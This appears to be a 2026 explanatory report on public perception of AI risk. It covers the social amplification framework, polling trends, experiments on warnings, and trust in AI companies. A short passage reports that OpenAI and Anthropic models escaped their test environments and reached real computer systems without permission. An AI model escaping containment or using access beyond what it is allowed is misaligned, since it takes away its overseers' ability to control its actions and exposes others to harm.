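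The German survey of 71 scenarios remains the most useful comparison for loss of control. Its participants leaned slightly towards expecting that humans will lose control of AI within ten years, but considered the destruction of humanity unlikely. In the American polls, 27 percent of voters called extinction likely and 37 percent of adults saw at least a significant risk of AI destroying humanity. The German results are averages on a scale and the American ones are percentages of people, so comparing them cannot establish which public is more afraid. A pollster could find out by asking random samples in both countries the same question, translated, in the same month.

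## How incidents and warnings change public concern

Almost everyone learns about AI incidents secondhand, from journalists, politicians and friends, so their concern depends on what these sources pass on as well as on what happened. In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their models had gained access to real computer systems without permission. In September, a researcher's warning about human extinction drew more than 100 million views. Concern about AI was already rising by then, and polls cannot show clearly how much these events added to it. Experiments give better evidence that warnings change people's answers, at least for a short time.

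### The social amplification of risk

The social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and groups increase or reduce public concern about a hazard. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed the idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause widespread alarm and heavy economic losses. They took the metaphor from communications theory, in which anyone who relays a message strengthens some parts of it and weakens others before passing it on.

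The process starts with an event, such as an accident or the discovery of a polluted well. The event produces signals, which are information people can use to draw conclusions about the hazard. Scientists, risk managers, journalists, activists, public agencies and friends then act as "amplification stations". Each notices only some of the information, interprets it and passes it on.

Four features of information about a hazard can increase public concern: its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words bring to mind. Volume matters even when coverage is accurate, because repeated stories keep one hazard on people's minds and draw attention away from others. Balanced coverage may do little to reduce concern. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

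People then judge the information with mental shortcuts such as the affect heuristic, weigh it against their values and discuss it with people they trust. Some stop buying a product, join a protest or demand new rules. These responses can have wider consequences, such as lost sales, stricter regulation or distrust of similar technologies, and news of those consequences can set off another round of public reaction.

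Kasperson and colleagues compare this spread to ripples in a pond. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including their own, fell by over 25 percent.

The same process can reduce concern. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as well-documented dangers that attracted little public interest.

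Kasperson and colleagues rejected the division between "true" and "distorted" risk, although the word "amplification" suggests that the public exaggerates a hazard's true size. They argued that public alarm can correct expert assessments that leave out indirect harms. But they also started from risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", which makes expert opinion the baseline. Experts disagree widely about AI risk, so comparing public concern before and after an event is safer than comparing it with any expert estimate.

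### Three Mile Island as a signal event

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Kasperson and colleagues considered it unlikely that anyone would die from the radioactivity it released, but wrote that few accidents in American history had cost society so much. The accident devastated the company that ran the plant. It also led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors around the world and greater public opposition to nuclear power. (It was not the only cause of the industry's decline, since American utilities were already cancelling planned reactors before 1979.)

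Three Mile Island is the standard example of a signal event, an incident that alarms people because of what it suggests about future harm, regardless of how much damage it did. A train crash can kill dozens without changing how people see railways, because they already know how trains crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more concern if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the technology, and so worse accidents may follow.

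An accident can give people some reason to doubt experts' estimate of a risk, even if nobody died. Suppose engineers expect one serious accident in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, and the first occurs after only 500. If their estimate was right, the chance of an accident that early was about 5 percent.

Other reactions to the accident had less to do with evidence. During the crisis, people heard that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor. The explosion never happened, but Kasperson and colleagues are certain the report increased fear near the plant and around the world. Efforts to reassure the public may have added to the danger. Operators in many countries began to shut down and restart their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

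### Explaining events after they happen

A framework with so many stations and mechanisms can fit almost any outcome. If an accident causes alarm, researchers can point to heavy coverage or a frightening symbol, and if it doesn't, they can say that society attenuated the risk. To explain the public's reaction rather than just describe it, they must be able to specify in advance which will happen.

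From the start, Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and wrote that its power to predict public responses "must await the test of time". The framework can still help researchers decide what to measure, such as the volume of coverage or the extent of disagreement among experts.

Parts of the framework also make testable predictions. If signal value matters, accidents in unfamiliar and apparently uncontrollable systems should cause more concern than equally deadly accidents in familiar ones. Kasperson and colleagues also listed events that could have high signal value, along with what people might conclude from each. People who hear that hazardous waste has spread beyond its site may conclude that the managers are not in control. If a regulator or company official resigns on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that the managers are concealing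 the risks and cannot be trusted. Both kinds of event had close counterparts in AI in 2026.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. In July, after the OpenAI incident, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

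On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, not fake. Coxon also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop superintelligence.

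The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed the company was trying its best.

Coxon's post had over 115 million views on 9 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), and over 150 million a day later, according to Fortune (2026). Huamani writes that his posts reached more than 100 million people. That figure is probably too high, because one person can view a post several times, and a view does not mean anyone read it.

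Politicians and institutions soon passed the warning on. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. In the same week, the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place, as another article in Fortune (2026) reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the resignation and its warning as an event in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

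Some coverage also changed the message. The figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published on 16 September, matches Politico's poll, which asked about the size of a risk, not about fear. Readers who saw only the headline would have thought that most Americans were afraid, which might have made them more worried.

#### Why this warning spread

Other safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours. Both resignations fit the entry in Kasperson and colleagues' list, as Coxon's does, but Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's. Knowing that resignations can be signal events would not have helped anyone predict which one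 would alarm the public.

Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more receptive because of a backlash against data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64 percent said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst about them. But opinion turned against data centres in February and March, just when Sharma resigned, and Sharma's post drew the fewest views of the three. The backlash may have needed time to grow, or something else may have mattered more.

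One possible explanation is that people found Coxon credible. Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers backed him in public, so the company could not easily dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. He also told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). This weakened the common suspicion that AI researchers exaggerate the power of their products to raise the value of their companies. The summer's incidents had also given people a recent example of models acting outside their limits.

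Chance may have played a part too. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can begin because a few widely followed accounts happen to share a post early. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right. One enormous success and a few smaller ones are also too few cases to show which of these explanations is correct.

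### Polls before and after September

The incidents and Coxon's warning drew enormous attention, but a poll taken afterward showed no rise in public concern. In September 2026, Quinnipiac repeated its March question about whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm fell from 55 to 53 percent and the share expecting more good stayed at 34 percent, a result Quinnipiac described as "little changed".

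This is good evidence against a large change in that opinion. If Quinnipiac's September sample was about as large as its March sample of 1,397 people, the 2-point fall has a margin of error of at least 3.7 points. A small rise is therefore possible, but a 10-point jump is very unlikely.

It is much weaker evidence that the warnings had no effect, because Coxon warned about extinction and Quinnipiac asked about everyday life. Opposite changes could also have cancelled out in the six months between the polls, for example if the incidents worried some people while others found AI more useful than they had expected. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is closer to Coxon's warning, but Quinnipiac published its 73 percent without an earlier figure for comparison.

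YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll conducted with *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov linked these findings to that week's series of warnings, and did the same for its British findings in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

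The American results should be compared with care because the pollsters did not always survey the same population. The September poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026) covered 1,401 registered voters, while the late August poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026) covered 1,592 adult citizens. Registered voters are older on average than other adults, so the two polls could differ even if nobody changed their mind. A fair comparison would use only the registered voters in both.

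YouGov (2026) states in its notes on a July poll that its respondents come from an opt-in panel. This matters less when measuring a change in concern between two polls than when estimating the level of concern from one. If the panel always contains too many worried people, for example, the error affects both polls and largely disappears when one result is subtracted from the other.

Quinnipiac and YouGov can both be right, since more people may consider the risks very serious without expecting more harm in their own lives. Even an undisputed rise in concern in September would not show that Coxon caused it, because in the same month the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, politicians took up the subject, and disputes over data centres continued.

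#### Concern was already rising

Several pollsters have repeated questions over longer periods. Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, has asked people whether AI has tremendous potential to improve life or presents significant risks, such as job losses and loss of privacy. Gallup (2026) has asked whether AI will reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. YouGov asked its question about the end of humanity in both 2023 and 2026.

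| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI presents significant risks | About 33% (2020) | About 49% (January 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Concerned about the end of humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| Concerned about the end of humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

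Research!America's figures imply an average rise in concern of about 3 percentage points a year, all of it before the summer incidents. Pew found a similar trend. Roser notes that people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one in 2021 and almost six to one in June 2026. On 18 August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported growing concern among young adults, who worried about jobs. Polls would therefore probably have shown more concern in September 2026 than in September 2025 even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

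The overall trend seems to average out large political differences. Over three years, concern about the end of humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. This fits Kasperson and colleagues' claim that people interpret risks partly through the groups they belong to. But the two groups may also follow different news, or the kinds of people who call themselves liberal may have changed.

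A survey already under way on 8 September could provide better evidence about the effect of Coxon's warning. People interviewed on the 6th and the 10th would differ mainly in whether they could have heard it, as long as early and late respondents are otherwise similar. If concern about extinction rose while concern about, say, privacy stayed the same, the warning would be a more likely cause than a general change of mood.

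Repeated surveys with identical questions would also help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one in which about 1,300 randomly recruited adults answered core questions about AI in February and March, and a similar number answered the same questions in June and July. Both rounds came before Coxon's post, so they provide a baseline that includes some of the trend from earlier in the year.

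### Experiments with warnings

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by deciding who sees a warning. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises their three online experiments, which were published in 2025 and involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

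In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about AI catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe, so warnings can cause concern. The headlines did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that people can take both seriously.

This answers the complaint only as it applies to individual readers. Critics may also mean that talk of extinction takes newspaper space and parliamentary time away from problems such as biased hiring software. An experiment with headlines cannot test that, because showing headlines to participants does not change what newspapers cover or parliaments debate.

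#### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a much smaller study, measured the effect of a long argument by comparing the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the dangers of superintelligence. He then discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions.

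Attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of these ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

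| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers changed their views most, possibly because they were hearing many of the arguments for the first time. The fall among self-described experts came from only two people, so it means very little.

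The study had no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject. This is a smaller problem than usual, because little besides the event could have changed people's answers in about an hour. It is harder to tell whether their beliefs changed too, because the attendees knew which answer the speaker favoured and some may have wanted to please him, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and one of the study's two authors.

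Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 did not complete the second or could not be matched to it. If those 40 people did not change their estimates, the average rise would be about 4 points instead of 6. The audience was also far from typical. Its mean estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

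#### Does human-like language matter?

Journalists often write that AI models "think", "decide" or "escape". Critics worry that describing machines in human terms, known as anthropomorphism, gives readers a false idea of what AI can do. This language might also make readers more concerned about AI, since Kasperson and colleagues thought the associations of words could amplify concern.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this question with 815 Americans. In the main experiment, participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. Each text had two versions with the same content but different wording. In one, for example, language models "behave in ways" they shouldn't according to mathematical theories, while in the other they "exhibit patterns"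 that challenge those theories. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced systems.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if the wording has an effect with how likely they are if it has none. For loss of control, the combined results for language models and film recommendations gave moderate evidence that the wording made no difference. The results for language models alone were inconclusive, which matters because people who worry about losing control of AI are more likely to be thinking of chatbots than film recommendations.

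Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's impact on society much less positively. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the articles had an effect as if they had none, a ratio called the Bayes factor. They also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The result for loss of control was again inconclusive, so this experiment does not show whether warnings of catastrophe make people more afraid of losing control.

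The finding about safety testing is less secure than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. People might have given more pessimistic answers the second time because the questions had changed rather than because of the reading. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two wordings, because both groups answered the same questions. It also doesn't undermine the finding about society, which rests on one question that participants answered twice.

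Overall, a text's content seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. But the texts in the main experiment were neutral explanations, and participants read them only once. Describing AI in human terms could have a larger effect in repeated news stories about models that "escape" from a test, where the wording also suggests the system wanted to get out.

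## Trust in the people who control AI

Someone who reads that an AI model has escaped its test environment can't inspect the model or check the company's repairs, so she has to decide whether to believe the people in charge. Distrust of those people may explain part of what surveys record as fear of AI, and why some groups fear it more than others. But trust is only modestly related to perceived risk, and disliking a technology can make people distrust whoever runs it.

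### Relying on other people for safety

Most people know too little about science and technology to judge the risks themselves, so they depend on industry and public institutions for protection, as *The Effect of Social Trust on Citizens' Health Risk Perception* explains. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust as the willingness to rely on those responsible for managing technology, the environment or public health. People need this kind of trust when they can't control a risk themselves, as when patients who can't test a drug depend on a regulator to do it.

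Eiser and White write in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* that people look for an adviser who knows more than they do and wants to tell them the truth. An adviser may have only one of these qualities, so *Tangled Webs of Trust* separates trust in competence from trust in motives. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* describes the trust, confidence and cooperation model, which makes a similar distinction. People trust an institution if its intentions and values seem similar to their own, and have confidence in it if its past performance suggests that things will go as expected. In this model, trust also influences confidence, so a resident who thinks a chemical company cares only about profit may have little confidence in its safety even after ten years without a leak.

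Distrust of AI companies can likewise concern their intentions or their competence. People who think the companies would knowingly risk other people's lives distrust their intentions, and better engineering would not reassure them. Others think the companies' engineers mean well but can't control what they build, which is closer to AI safety researchers' fear of losing control. Hubinger's warning in September was mostly about the companies' competence, while Coxon's was also about their intentions.

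### Does trust matter most when people know little?

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities. Participants judged each hazard's risks and benefits, how much they knew about it and how much they trusted the authorities managing it. For hazards that people knew little about, trust correlated strongly with both perceived risk and perceived benefit. For hazards they knew well, neither correlation was significant. The researchers concluded that people use trust as a substitute for knowledge. If so, trust should matter a lot for AI, which the Italian workers in the 2025 survey rated as the least known of seven digital hazards.

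A much larger replication contradicted this. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, collected ratings of 33 hazards, including the original 25, from 1,070 people. The table shows how much perceived risk changes, in standard deviations, when confidence in the authorities is one standard deviation higher. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

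| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the hazard | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Personal control over the hazard | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Trust mattered slightly more when people felt knowledgeable, the reverse of the original result. The difference is so small that knowledge probably has little practical effect on how strongly trust is linked to perceived risk. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been due to chance in a small sample, or that the internet has since made people less dependent on authorities.

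Trust also mattered slightly more to people who felt they lacked personal control, most clearly for hazards they often encountered. This fits the idea that people who can't protect themselves rely on someone who can. But Pauer and colleagues had not planned this analysis in detail beforehand, and they treat it as exploratory. They also asked people whether they had less or more control than they would like, so a patient who is happy to leave an operation to her surgeon would count as having enough control, although she has almost none.

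The list included social media but not AI. Participants rated their knowledge of social media at 5.69 out of 7, higher than for almost any other item, but their confidence in the authorities regulating it at only 2.77, compared with 5.28 for firefighting. Using chatbots every day may therefore do little to increase people's trust in AI regulators.

Across all 33 hazards, people with more confidence in the authorities saw less risk on average, but the correlation was only −0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the differences between people in perceived risk. The link may be weak partly because trust can also increase fear. People who trust a health agency believe its warnings, and people who trust Coxon or Hubinger have more reason to fear AI.

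### Why bad news outweighs good news

In 1993, Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He had asked students how invented news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news generally lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The main exception was news that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had been created with the legal power to shut the plant down. This raised trust considerably, perhaps because people have less need to trust a plant's managers when somebody else can overrule them.

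In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found the same asymmetry. But participants with clear opinions interpreted events to fit those opinions. Most of the British public opposed the food, so bad news could have a larger average effect than good news even if nobody gave it special weight. Among undecided people, bad news still had more effect, as Slovic's principle predicts.

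The same could happen with AI. In a September 2026 poll, 74 percent of respondents distrusted AI companies and 24 percent trusted them. Suppose bad news lowers trust by one point, but only among distrustful people, and good news raises it by one point, but only among trusting people. Bad news would then lower average trust by 0.74 points, while good news would raise it by only 0.24. Bad news would have about three times the effect solely because more people were distrustful to begin with.

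A more basic problem is that trust and perceived risk may both express a person's general attitude to a technology, as the psychologists Eiser, Miles and Frewer proposed in 2002. Someone who dislikes genetically modified food would then consider it dangerous and its makers untrustworthy, without either belief causing the other. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit weakened when they held trust constant. This could mean that trust influences both judgments, or that it also expresses the same attitude. In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), Siegrist acknowledges that most studies in the field are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause, and calls for experiments to test whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

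If a general attitude causes distrust, a company can't do much about it by publishing reassuring reports, because sceptics will read them sceptically. Poortinga and Pidgeon identified more practical measures as most important for maintaining trust in regulation, including labelling the products, consulting the public, making companies liable for damage and providing a test to detect modified food. Most of these would give outsiders some power to check on companies or hold them responsible.

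### Fear of AI or fear of AI companies?

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Only 3 percent had a lot. The question did not distinguish distrust of the leaders' motives from distrust of their competence. It's also hard to tell how much of this distrust is specific to AI without similar figures for the leaders of banks or oil companies.

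People have little confidence in politicians either. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Yet most people wanted the government to keep AI under human control. These views are compatible, just as someone can want strict food inspections and have a low opinion of the inspectors. They might also explain why independent safety standards are so popular, since people may see them as protection from both companies and politicians.

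Some people who worry about control are thinking of companies. Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old science teacher from Utah quoted by Fortune, described Trump's policy as "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) report in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* that participants in a British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) felt powerless over AI because governments and corporations drive its development.

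The American poll figures can't show how common this is. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 74 percent distrusted AI leaders. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 54 percent of Americans would hold both (0.73 × 0.74), but the true share could be anything from 47 to 73 percent. To find a connection, the pollster would have to compare how worried trusting and distrustful people are, and even then a general dislike of AI could explain any difference. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem, because people who suspected powerful humans of misusing AI usually suspected AI itself as well.

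An experiment could separate fear of the companies that control AI from fear of AI itself. Each participant would read one of four descriptions of an AI system that manages a city's water supply. The operator would be either a company they distrust or a public body they trust, and it either could or could not reliably switch the system off. If people mainly fear companies, they would be more afraid when the company runs the system, even if it can reliably switch the system off. If they fear AI itself, a system that can't be reliably switched off would alarm them whoever runs it.

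However, participants who distrust the company may not believe that its switch works. They would then seem to fear companies when they actually fear a machine that nobody can stop. The description could have an independent inspector report whether the switch works, and the researchers could ask participants whether they believed the description.

### Cultural theory as a rival to dread

Distrust of companies also matters in cultural theory, which explains fear by people's values rather than a hazard's qualities. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people fear whatever threatens the way of life they favour. Egalitarians worry about technologies that concentrate wealth and power. Individualists worry more about restrictions on markets, and hierarchists about disorder and challenges to authority. Fatalists expect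 to have little influence over any of these threats.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, including Slovic, developed this into a psychological theory called cultural cognition. They proposed that people tend to accept factual claims that fit the values of their group. A person's opinion has almost no effect on a distant danger, but she can lose her friends' respect by disagreeing with them about it. In 2009, Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment on nanotechnology, which most of their American participants knew little about. People with different worldviews had similar opinions of it when they received no information, but disagreed after reading the same balanced description.

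Dread and cultural theory are only partly competing explanations, because cultural theory is meant to explain why people with different worldviews disagree about the same hazard. A technology could score high on dread overall while people with different values still disagree about its risks.

Worldviews have not explained these disagreements very well. Sjöberg found that worldviews usually account for only about 5 to 10 percent of the variance in perceived risk. The psychologist Sander van der Linden argued in 2016 that cultural cognition mainly explains why opposing political groups disagree about a few contested issues, and is not a general theory of culture or thinking.

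Cultural theory can easily explain opinions about AI after the fact. Egalitarians could fear AI because it enriches a few companies, and hierarchists because it undermines doctors, teachers and other traditional authorities. Individualists might welcome the inventions it makes possible or resent being monitored with it. Unless researchers specify in advance which concern they expect to be stronger, almost any result would fit the theory.

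### Conservatives and liberals

Castelo and Ward's 2021 research linked social conservatism to a dislike of relying on AI. To test when this link appears, they asked 417 Americans how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from diagnosing diseases to evaluating jokes. More conservative people trusted AI slightly less with consequential tasks (a standardised coefficient of −0.04), but not detectably less with inconsequential ones.

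In another study, Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to consider AI that drives a car or AI that recommends music. Conservatism was associated with higher perceived risk for the car (0.27) but not for the music (0.04). Hardly anyone considered music recommendations risky, which left little room for conservatives and liberals to differ, so the result may not mean that conservatives are more sensitive to serious dangers.

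If conservative values cause this aversion, an argument that appeals to those values should reduce it. Castelo and Ward had 188 conservatives read one of two arguments for using AI in health care. One appealed to purity, tradition and loyalty, and the other to fairness and care. Average support was almost identical, at 6.23 and 6.26. A text of about 150 words may be too short to change anyone's mind, but the result does not support the cultural explanation.

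Sex was a more consistent predictor than age, income or education. In Castelo and Ward's first study, women rated the risks of AI diagnosis and driverless cars 10 or 11 points higher than men did on a 100-point scale.

By 2026, the political pattern looked very different. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's repeated polls, concern that AI could end humanity had grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives.

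The earlier and later results don't necessarily conflict. Castelo and Ward asked about relying on AI for particular tasks, while pollsters asked about its development and dangers. A conservative can, for example, refuse to ride in a driverless car and still want the United States to build AI faster than China.

AI became more capable for everyone between 2023 and 2026, so new capabilities alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. One possible explanation is cultural cognition, meaning that people follow cues from their own side. Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Republicans may have adopted his view. Another possible explanation is that Democrats see more danger in AI when a president they distrust is responsible for regulating it. If so, their concern should fall under a president they trust, even if AI stays the same.

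Party loyalty doesn't determine every opinion about AI. Labow reports that supporters of both parties agreed on human control, and that similar shares of each wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries, which were political issues long before AI.

### Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner and colleagues used the same 71 scenarios as in their larger German survey. The 52 participants from Germany and 60 from China each rated 15 of them. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

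| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Expected within ten years | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Risk | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Benefit | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Overall value | −11.9 | 19.7 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in expectations. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans but gave it more weight in their overall verdicts. They weighted risk and benefit about equally (−0.46 and 0.48), while the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk (0.72 and −0.34).

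General trust in other people can't easily explain the gap, because the German and Chinese groups scored almost the same (4.01 and 4.03). But the survey did not measure trust in AI companies or governments, which is more relevant to AI. Brauner and colleagues cite earlier research that found stronger support for government control of technology in China than in Germany.

The samples are too small and unusual to represent either country. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks and asked where they came from, so some of the Chinese participants may have been living in Germany. Each group gave only about a dozen ratings per scenario. The Chinese sample also had far more women, but this probably didn't cause the gap, since women in Castelo and Ward's research saw more risk in AI than men did.

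Other studies suggest caution about attributing views of AI to national culture. Brauner and colleagues cite Sindermann and colleagues (2022), who found that a Chinese sample accepted AI more readily than a German one but did not fear it less. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of 20 countries in which age, sex and education explained opinions of AI better than national culture did.

### "Vigilant trust" in China

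A larger Chinese survey found that trust and concern can go together. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with 10,294 adults from 31 provinces, conducted between October 2024 and February 2025. Participants rated the benefits and risks of AI and how willing they were to accept 11 uses of it. They also reported whether they were inclined to trust automated technology in general and whether they considered it competent, well-intentioned and principled.

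After controlling for knowledge of AI and the other forms of trust, people who considered AI well-intentioned saw less risk (a coefficient of −0.20). Believing it was competent made no clear difference. People who were generally inclined to trust AI saw slightly more risk (0.07), and those who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI (a correlation of 0.11). Ding and colleagues call this combination of openness and awareness of danger "vigilant trust".

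Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make them appear more trusting, more worried and more accepting of AI at once. This habit can't explain why people who believed in good intentions tended to see less risk, so that result is more convincing. The analysis also left out the 36 percent of respondents who answered "do not know" to key questions, so it mostly describes people who felt they knew enough about AI to have an opinion.

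The survey measured trust in technology, not in the people who control it. But software has no goodwill in the ordinary sense, so some respondents may have been thinking of the companies or officials behind it. Ding and colleagues suggest that Chinese people may accept AI despite its risks because they trust the authorities to protect them. If so, institutional control would be making up for a lack of personal control. Testing this would require a survey that also measures how much people trust the government to regulate AI.

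## Whether public fears match experts' threat models

Public estimates of the danger from floods or car accidents can be checked against death statistics. No such statistics exist for an AI catastrophe, so researchers usually judge whether the public exaggerates or underestimates the danger by comparing its views with those of AI experts. The two groups rank many of AI's dangers similarly, but in a German survey the public considered losing control of AI much more likely than the experts did. It is less clear whether members of the public who fear this imagine the same chain of events as the researchers who warn about it.

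### Experts in place of statistics

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and colleagues compared people's risk scores with technical estimates of annual deaths and found that experts' scores followed the estimates closely. It became the accepted view that experts judge risks differently from the public, and more accurately. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies comparing the two groups and found little evidence for either claim. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics that are related to perceived risk.

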